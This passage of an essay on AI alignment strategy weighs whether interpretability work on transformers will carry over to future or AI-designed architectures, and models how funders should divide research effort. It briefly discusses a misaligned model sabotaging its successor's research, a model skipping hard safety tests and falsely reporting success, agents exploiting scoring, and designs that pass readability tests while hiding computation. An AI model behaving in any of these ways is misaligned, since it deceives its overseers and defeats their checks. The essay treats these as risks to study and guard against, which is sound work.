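| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 150 million | 34.93 | 33.84 |
| | 1.3 billion | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions, % correct | 150 million | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| | 1.3 billion | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Finding planted facts, % correct | 150 million | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| | 1.3 billion | 66.9 | 67.3 |

The new design looks slightly better, but its lead in finding planted facts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4 in the larger model. Each design has only one score at each size, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

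No leading model is publicly known to use an AI-designed architecture, although outsiders can't check the closed models. Companies do use AI to speed up the software that runs existing architectures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that made one operation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The agent also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a similar system.

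These are the companies' own figures, and Davis notes that nobody outside Google could use or study AlphaEvolve when he reviewed it. They also measure how much the agents' code saved, not how much of the companies' research AI does. More efficient code is the easiest kind of AI progress for alignment researchers to deal with, because a faster matrix multiplication still gives the same product and their methods don't need porting.

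### Faster changes of design

Agents that test ideas around the clock could make each architecture obsolete sooner, which would favour alignment methods that don't depend on a particular architecture. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach expects the next architecture transition to be faster than any before it. One of his examples is AutoResearch, a 630-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits training code and runs five-minute experiments. The agent found about 20 improvements that also worked on larger models.

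But even with more ideas, testing each one at full size takes a lot of computation. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of weights multiplied by its number of training tokens. Liu and colleagues used 150 million weights and 15 billion tokens for their small tests, and 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens for their large one. One large test therefore took about 58 times as much computation as a small one, nearly as much as training all 63 designs in the agents' search. Kimi K3 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the model in the large test. A company would still have to risk an expensive training run on a new design, even if an AI system proposed it.

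Agents also tend to propose similar designs. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models' proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) finds that a language model's proposals improve a design quickly and then stop helping, after which a conventional search can improve it further.

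Liu and colleagues gave their agents different scientific backgrounds to counter this narrowness. Without the backgrounds, the agents found nothing better after attempt 22, while the full team found its best design at attempt 68. They ran only one search of each kind, but the results suggest that some of the narrowness comes from how people set up the agents.

Cheap AI labour could also lead to architectures that differ much more from today's. Current architectures suit developers with a lot of computing power but few skilled researchers, who can train one large network on everything without working out the details themselves. With millions of AI workers, a developer might build a system piece by piece. To teach it law, for example, a language model might adjust the system's weights and modules directly rather than train it on textbooks. Nobody has shown that this would work. If it did, methods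 that assume a single trained network with one main stream of activations might not suit the resulting system.

The searches so far suggest a milder change. Liu and colleagues kept the MLPs, the number of layers and the width of the residual stream fixed, and let the agents change only the recurrent part. A researcher could train a probe on the new model's residual stream just as before, but would have to account for the extra vector c to explain how the layer's memory works. If this continues, work on particular token-mixing layers will become outdated faster, but work on the residual stream will not.

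### Automated porting

AI agents could also adapt interpretability tools to new architectures. If an agent could port a circuit-tracing tool in a day, a developer would have less reason to avoid tools that depend on the architecture.

The best evidence that agents can do useful alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one fault in a target model, such as deception or sycophancy. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the target's scores on safety benchmarks and tried again. Anthropic did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model, and rejected methods that made the target noticeably worse at general knowledge, maths or following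 instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults in the study. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the "deception safety gap" and the researchers 20%. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The result shows that agents can search productively when methods are easy to test, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

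The study doesn't directly test porting. The agents developed ways to train a model, not tools for reading its activations, and the reported checks used new benchmarks and larger models but not a different architecture. Every fault also had a benchmark to measure it, whereas a researcher porting a deception probe to a new design may have no reliable way to tell which answers are deceptive.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) comes closer. AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe, then generated and tested about 2,500 variants. People still had to set up the task and judge whether the probes could be trusted. When a probe did worse on new data than on the data AlphaEvolve was optimising for, they had to notice, work out why and run the search again.

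That suggests which ports will become easy first. Relevance propagation, for example, needed new rules for Mamba. A program can score such rules without human judgement, so an agent could try hundreds overnight and keep the best. The agent could also test a ported tool on models with planted decision rules, as Zhong and colleagues did in *Pando*. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a tool would reveal an aim that arose by accident.

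The ease of adapting tools to new architectures justifies studying transformers in depth only if agents are better at adapting old tools than at inventing new ones. In the Anthropic study, starting the agents on human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. If the same were true of interpretability, agents might build good tools for a new architecture without anyone having studied transformers closely. The lasting value of studying transformers would then be well-understood examples that people could use to check the agents' tools.

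### The alignment of the designer

Alignment research on transformers may be useful even if no dangerous system is ever a transformer, because today's language models are likely to help build their successors. A badly misaligned model could sabotage research on its successor, or train the successor to pursue the model's goals instead of the developer's.

A model could also do harm without plotting to. Suppose a developer asks a language model to check that a new system is safe, and the model runs the easy tests, skips the hard ones and confidently reports success. Alignment research on current models aims to prevent this too, by making models try hard and report honestly when nobody can easily check their work. A developer who trusted her language model could also use it to monitor the new system, which would help even if that system had a very different design.

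This is an argument from indirect transfer. Today's research needn't apply to the successor, as long as it improves the AI that builds and watches the successor. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that link. Let p₁ be the chance that today's model is aligned, and let each later p be the chance that a system is aligned given that its predecessor was. If only an aligned system can produce an aligned successor, the chance that the n-th system is aligned is

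p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ.

With five systems and a value of 0.9 for each, this comes to 0.59. Research that raised only p₁, from 0.9 to 0.99, would bring it to 0.65. If the same research also made today's model better at aligning its successor, raising p₂ to 0.99 as well, the result would be 0.71. Indirect transfer therefore matters most if the skill and honesty of one generation improve the next.

An AI system probably doesn't have to be aligned to produce an aligned successor. A developer might get useful work from a misaligned model by giving it only low-stakes tasks, checking its output or offering it something in return for cooperation. These measures would make it less critical that today's models be aligned, though few people would choose to depend on them.

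One objection is that a more helpful and reliable model is also better at capabilities research, so aligning it could bring the successor sooner and leave less time to prepare. This objection applies to most alignment research, but it is stronger here because the argument depends on the model doing the research.

A more important limit is that indirect transfer justifies work on current models in general, but not on attention heads in particular. Behavioural tests and probes also help developers align language models. Indirect transfer is therefore a reason to invest in transformer-specific tools only where they reveal something that general methods miss. Sabotage by a capable research agent may be such a case, since the agent would have the opportunity and skill to make its results look normal. But nobody has yet shown that circuit analysis would catch it.

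### Alignment research that looks sound

Even if today's models are honest and hard-working, their research could be wrong in ways that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a sequence in which AI agents and people use each generation of models to align the next. If they find no solution, they know they have failed and can stop. Undetected systematic errors are more dangerous, because everyone believes the research has succeeded.

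The danger comes from tasks with no clear score. Reviewers can measure whether an agent has shortened training time. Deciding whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a much more capable one takes judgement, and both the agent and the people reviewing its work may overlook the same problem.

Agents can go wrong even when their work is scored. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), they recovered 97% of the performance gap but also found ways to exploit the scoring.

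A change of architecture makes such errors harder to spot, because a method can pass every test on the design it was developed for and still fail on a new one. For example, an agent that audited the looped model Ouro with a final-layer lens might wrongly report that the model's early loops do nothing of interest. A reviewer who knew the lens only from ordinary transformers might not question this unless they also understood why the lens works.

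Some alignment researchers conclude that people can't leave the problem to AI. They think the present approach to building AI will almost certainly be replaced before AI far surpasses humans, so people must understand for themselves what will carry over to the next one. Otherwise, they won't be able to recognise good research when an AI produces it. In their view, it doesn't help much if the change comes only after AI has taken over most of the research, because people have to judge the research before they can safely hand it over.

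Others think this asks too much. They argue that much progress in mature fields comes from small improvements that fit together, and that AI may become able to replace human researchers before any new paradigm is needed. People would then have to decide whether to trust the AI's judgement. They could examine that judgement on other questions, much as a patient can choose a good surgeon without being able to assess the operation. The first group replies that a convincing but wrong argument would mislead people making that choice. They add that people would need reason to expect the AI's successors, and their successors in turn, to stay aligned.

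Neither side has much direct evidence, since nobody has yet handed over alignment research on this scale. But the surgeon comparison depends on a record of past operations. A model that has worked only on transformers has no record with other designs, so its success is weak evidence that its methods would work on them. Developers could start building this record by asking agents to develop a method on a transformer, then testing it on an architecture the agents had not seen, as Anthropic did with unseen benchmarks.

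Until then, the case for human understanding is fairly strong. People need to know what each method assumes and which changes would break it, though they don't need to master every new architecture. Detailed work on transformers is one of the main ways they have learned about these assumptions and limits.

### Keeping successors readable

Developers could avoid much of the problem by requiring each successor to keep a design that existing interpretability tools work on. Agents already work within similar limits. Liu and colleagues rejected any design that took 1.2 times as long per training step as Gated DeltaNet-2, and ASI-Arch discarded designs in which later tokens could influence earlier ones. A developer could add an interpretability test, such as requiring probes and lenses to work about as well on the new design as on the old one.

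A search that ignores readability is unlikely to preserve it. Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction. Its best design predicted one of the two test datasets much better than Context-First DeltaNet, but found planted facts less often (26.7% of the time versus 29.8%). A search for capability alone could reduce readability in the same way, even if no agent intended it.

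If readability is only one part of the score, designers may give it up for a large enough gain in capability, so a fixed minimum would be safer. Even then, agents might find designs that pass the test while doing the important computation in parts of the model the test doesn't cover. Developers would have to keep some readability tests out of the search and change them from time to time.

There is only rough evidence about how much capability such a rule would sacrifice. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents search for new arrangements of layers, then trained one-billion-weight versions of the best designs. Their best transformer improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and their best mixture of transformer and Mamba layers improved it by 3.8%. Restricting that search to transformers would have given up a little over a third of the gain.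 A rule that protected only the residual stream might have given up none of it, since Mamba layers can write to an ordinary residual stream. But these are small models, and nobody can estimate how much capability would be lost by excluding undiscovered designs.

The rule would also have to define "readable". Requiring a transformer would not be enough, since DeepSeek calls V4 a transformer although it has no single residual stream. That requirement might also exclude good alternatives, because at least one interpretability researcher finds recurrent networks easier to study than language models. A better rule would protect particular properties, such as a main stream that researchers can read or text being the only route for long reasoning. Even those properties would not guarantee readable reasoning, because training can make a model's chain of thought less informative without changing the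 model's design.

Competition makes the rule hard to enforce, because a developer that dropped it could release a better or cheaper model than one that kept it. Governments and other developers couldn't verify compliance from a model's answers, and the leading companies keep their architectures secret, so inspectors would need access to the code and probably the weights. A company could impose the rule on its own research agents now, but it would be under the most pressure to drop it when the agents found an unreadable design that was much more capable.

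## How should research effort be divided?

Suppose a funder must split a fixed budget for alignment research between in-depth work on transformers, such as circuit analysis, and work on general methods that depend little on a model's architecture. A simple quantitative model can show which of the funder's beliefs most affect the split. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

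### A model with three numbers

- p is the chance that the AI systems that matter most keep the transformer features that deep work relies on.
- V is the value of a kind of work if they keep those features.
- s is the share of that value that survives if they don't.

The expected value of each kind of work is then

V[p + (1 − p)s].

Suppose p is 0.6. Let deep work have V = 2 and s = 0.3, and general work V = 1 and s = 0.9. These values describe someone who thinks deep work is twice as useful while the transformer lasts, but that most of its value disappears if the design changes. The expected values are

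deep work: 2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 1.44
general work: 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.96.

Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so she shouldn't spend everything on deep work just because 1.44 is the larger number. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that returns in a research field are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, and the next batch takes about as much work as everything before it.

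If x is the share of the budget that goes to deep work, the total value is

1.44 log x + 0.96 log(1 − x),

plus a term that depends only on the size of the budget. At the best split, she gains nothing by moving a dollar from one kind of work to the other, so the marginal returns are equal:

1.44/x = 0.96/(1 − x).

This gives x = 1.44/(1.44 + 0.96) = 0.6. In general, the best shares are proportional to the expected values.

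The table varies the numbers for deep work and keeps V and s for general work unchanged. The last column gives the cut to the total budget that would do as much damage as splitting the money evenly instead of in the best proportion.

| Case | p | s for deep work | V for deep work | Best share for deep work | Cost of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 60% | 2% |
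| The transformer features will probably disappear | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 49% | under 0.1% |
| They will probably disappear, and no deep work would survive | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 30% | 8% |
| Deep work is no more useful than general work | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 43% | 1% |

Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.2 is a large change of mind about the transformer's future, but it moves the best share by only 11 points. Lowering s to zero as well moves it by another 19, and halving V at the original p moves it by 17. Even if she were certain that the features would disappear, deep work would still get 40%, and if she were certain that they would stay, it would get 67%. How much of the work would survive and how useful it is can therefore matter as much as the odds on the transformer.

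The evidence supports all three numbers only loosely. The value of p depends on which transformer feature a method needs, and s varies from one method or finding to another. V = 2 is a hopeful assumption, since circuit tracing didn't help the auditor in *Pando*. The last row therefore deserves at least as much attention as the first.

The split doesn't have to be precise. In all four cases, an even split does no more harm than losing 8% of the budget. Extreme splits are much worse. Spending 90% on deep work when 60% is best does as much harm as losing 27% of the budget. The model probably exaggerates the harm of neglect, though, because log x falls without limit as x approaches zero.

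Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field. It can also fail when one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and a full understanding of a language model might be such a discovery. Even where the rule applies, it is approximate. In one of his examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of effort, the rate of return is about a quarter of what it was after 200, whereas logarithmic returns would make it a fifth.

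The shares also apply to all the work done by the time researchers need the results, so next year's grants may need a different split. Suppose the field has put 80 units of effort into deep work and 20 into general work. With the starting values, another unit is worth 1.44/80 = 0.018 in deep work and 0.96/20 = 0.048 in general work. The funder should then favour general work for a while, even though deep work should have the larger share overall. The real totals are hard to count because most interpretability papers study transformers, but some of these are still general work, such as papers that train probes.

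### What to do now and what to leave for later

The model treats all research as if it happened at once. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends a decade on one problem may learn that it was the wrong problem, that others would have solved it anyway, or that newer tools make it easy. Ord thinks specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

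He was writing when the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then more than 25 years away. The discount should be much smaller for systems that may arrive within a few years, but it still counts heavily against building tools for architectures that nobody has designed. Researchers adapted several methods to Mamba within months of its release, so they can mostly wait until a new architecture exists before porting methods to it.

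Deep work is harder to postpone because much of it has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that some steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Barez and colleagues give the example of research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and found a broader account. Tripling the number of researchers in 2023 would probably not have produced that account in 2023. Ord is less certain about serial depth than about his other factors, and the business examples he knows of suggest starting only a couple of years ahead.

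Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to favour the scenarios that come soonest. If human-level AI comes later, many more people will have worked on its safety by then, so one extra unit of work today makes less difference. He compares the value of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of work on soon / value of work on later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how well today's work is aimed) × (total work if later / total work if soon).

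He collected estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as work on the later one, although they thought the early scenario less than a quarter as likely. When he assumed that work done today also attracts more work in future, the result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. The estimates are over a decade old and varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work), so only the form of the argument is useful today.

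Cotton-Barratt adds that if AI may come soon, it could be better to make assumptions about what kind of AI will arise, so that researchers solve at least some cases. A more comprehensive approach might be preferable if there is more time. By this reasoning, short timelines favour deep work on current designs.

The effect on the funder's split is small, however. Suppose the systems that matter are equally likely to come soon or later, with p = 0.8 if soon and 0.4 if later. The average is 0.6, as before. If researchers will do ten times as much work in total in the later case, an extra unit today counts for a tenth as much there. Weighting the two cases accordingly raises p to

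(10 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4)/11 = 0.76,

and the best share for deep work goes from 60% to 63%.

Ord also argues that some work is worth more when people do it early, such as building skills, recruiting people, and course setting, which means finding out whether the field is heading in the right direction. An experiment that measures how much of a method survives on a new architecture is a form of course setting, because funders can use it to learn more about how well methods transfer while they can still change their plans.

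### Joint benefits, skills and specialisation

The model adds the values of the two kinds of work as though neither affected the other. In practice, each can make the other more useful, for example when a researcher checks a probe against a known circuit. Suppose this joint benefit takes the same logarithmic form, K log x + K log(1 − x). It then adds K to both expected values. With K = 0.5, the best share for deep work in the table's most pessimistic case becomes

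(0.40 + 0.5)/(0.40 + 0.92 + 2 × 0.5) = 39%,

up from 30%. The more the two kinds of work help each other, the closer the best split moves to half and half.

Researchers' skills, as well as their findings, can keep their value when model designs change, as happened when Olah's group moved from image networks to transformers. An estimate of s that counts only findings will therefore be too low. Ord makes a similar point about money, influence and other general-purpose resources, which keep their value when plans change. Skills carry over only if the researchers stay in the field and are willing to leave their old subject.

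The best division of effort for the field is also a poor guide for one person. Suppose Ana can produce six good circuit analyses or three good probing studies in a year, while Ben can produce two of either. Ana is better at both, but she gives up two circuit analyses for each probing study, while Ben gives up only one. If the field needs some of each, Ben should do the probing. A field can reach a 60–40 split by having six people in ten specialise in deep work, without anyone splitting their own time that way. Small teams have another reason to specialise: a team that divides its effort may never get past the slow early stage of either kind of work.

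### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

Calls for proposals show which research funders favour, though not how they finally spend the money. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, published a guide to 21 research areas for a $40 million call. The areas it starred as favourites include research on jailbreaks and backdoors, and control evaluations, which test whether a misaligned AI could carry out sabotage without its overseers catching it. None of these depends much on the architecture, so the call leaned towards architecture-general work.

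Seven of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas come under model transparency, and the starred one is practical uses of techniques that look inside a model. Applicants had to compare these techniques with the best available methods that use only inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy also wanted evidence that probes that monitor activations generalise to new kinds of data. The criteria for the seven areas don't require a method to work on more than one architecture.

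The guide discusses architecture in one of the seven areas, the design of models that are easier to interpret. Applicants could stay close to current language models, so that their findings would be more likely to transfer, or depart further to gain more transparency. For small design changes, the guide suggests running an established interpretability technique on both the new model and a conventional one. But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for such proposals, saying the topic has had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It was more open to training models that can do little without writing out their reasoning, which would protect chain-of-thought monitoring regardless of architecture.

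Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, issued two relevant calls in 2026. One, on trustworthy AI, offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Its research agenda includes the questions of which interventions change what a model has learned and when their effects "generalize across architectures, scales, and training regimes". Applicants can propose to study this, but they don't have to show that their own methods generalize in this way. The selection criteria cover fit with the agenda, rigour, impact, feasibility, the team and cost. Reviewers could count robustness to architecture under "generalizable insight", but the criteria don't name it.

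Schmidt Sciences' other call, a pilot programme on interpretability, offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deception in language models. It sought tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights. It also welcomed negative results showing that simpler training methods consistently do better. Research on sparse autoencoders was out of scope unless it measured their effect on monitoring or steering. These criteria don't mention architecture either.

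In the model's terms, both funders ask applicants for evidence of V but not of s. This is partly sensible, because researchers can measure usefulness on today's models but can only estimate what will survive on designs that don't exist yet. However, a reviewer who follows these criteria could give two equally useful methods the same score even if one would stop working in a model without attention heads.

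Standards within the field have a similar gap. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's internals: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They don't include transfer to another architecture as a separate dimension, although they describe finding out which parts of the field depend on architecture as a promising direction. They advise spreading investment across fields but don't give percentages.

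The labs' publications show the direction of their research, as with Google DeepMind's turn to simpler interpretability methods, but not how many people work in each area, so they give no figure to compare with the model's 60%.

Individual researchers may also put too little effort into preparing for designs they consider unlikely. Cotton-Barratt points out that when an improbable scenario doesn't happen, people tend to conclude that it was never a serious possibility. A researcher who spent five years on recurrent models could look foolish if transformers lasted, even if her choice had been reasonable. Funders can reduce this problem by judging such projects on what they expected when they made the grant.

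### Testing each method on a second architecture

Researchers can increase the share of deep work that survives by testing each new method on one model with a different design. The expected-value model gives a rough idea of how much effort this is worth. If the test leads a researcher to remove an unnecessary assumption, her project's s might rise from 0.3 to 0.4. At p = 0.6, this raises the project's expected value from 1.44 to 1.52, so the test is worth up to about 5% of her time. At p = 0.2, the value rises from 0.88 to 1.04, and the test is worth up to about 15% of her time.

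These figures justify a quick check, but not a full repetition of every study. They leave out what other people learn from the result, which could be worth more than the improvement to the method. A failure would also be informative if the researcher published it.

The best second model for testing a method depends on the method's assumptions and the purpose of the test. Mamba is a demanding test for a method that refers to attention heads. DeepSeek-V4 would be a more informative test for a probe or a lens because it has several residual streams. A hybrid such as Qwen3.5 is a good choice for covering designs that companies already use. To find out whether architecture caused a difference, the researcher should compare two models trained on the same data, such as Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

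She should include at least one case with a known answer, such as the same decision rule planted in both models. Without one, she couldn't tell whether a failure came from the architecture or from a mistake in porting the method.

Other ways of serving both aims take even less effort. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviours and components they examined, and which tools they used. A researcher could add a sentence on which features of a model's architecture her method needs. She could also describe a circuit by its steps as well as its parts, since the steps are more likely to carry over to other architectures. Varied examples of honest and deceptive text are useful for training deception probes on any language model.

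Not every project has to serve both aims. Cotton-Barratt prefers a portfolio of efforts aimed at different scenarios over a search for one strategy that handles them all well. Some of the most useful in-depth work on one architecture may have no counterpart in another, and requiring a test on a second architecture would then waste time. Funders could instead ask every applicant which features of the architecture their method needs, and offer extra money for a second test when the answer suggests it would be informative.
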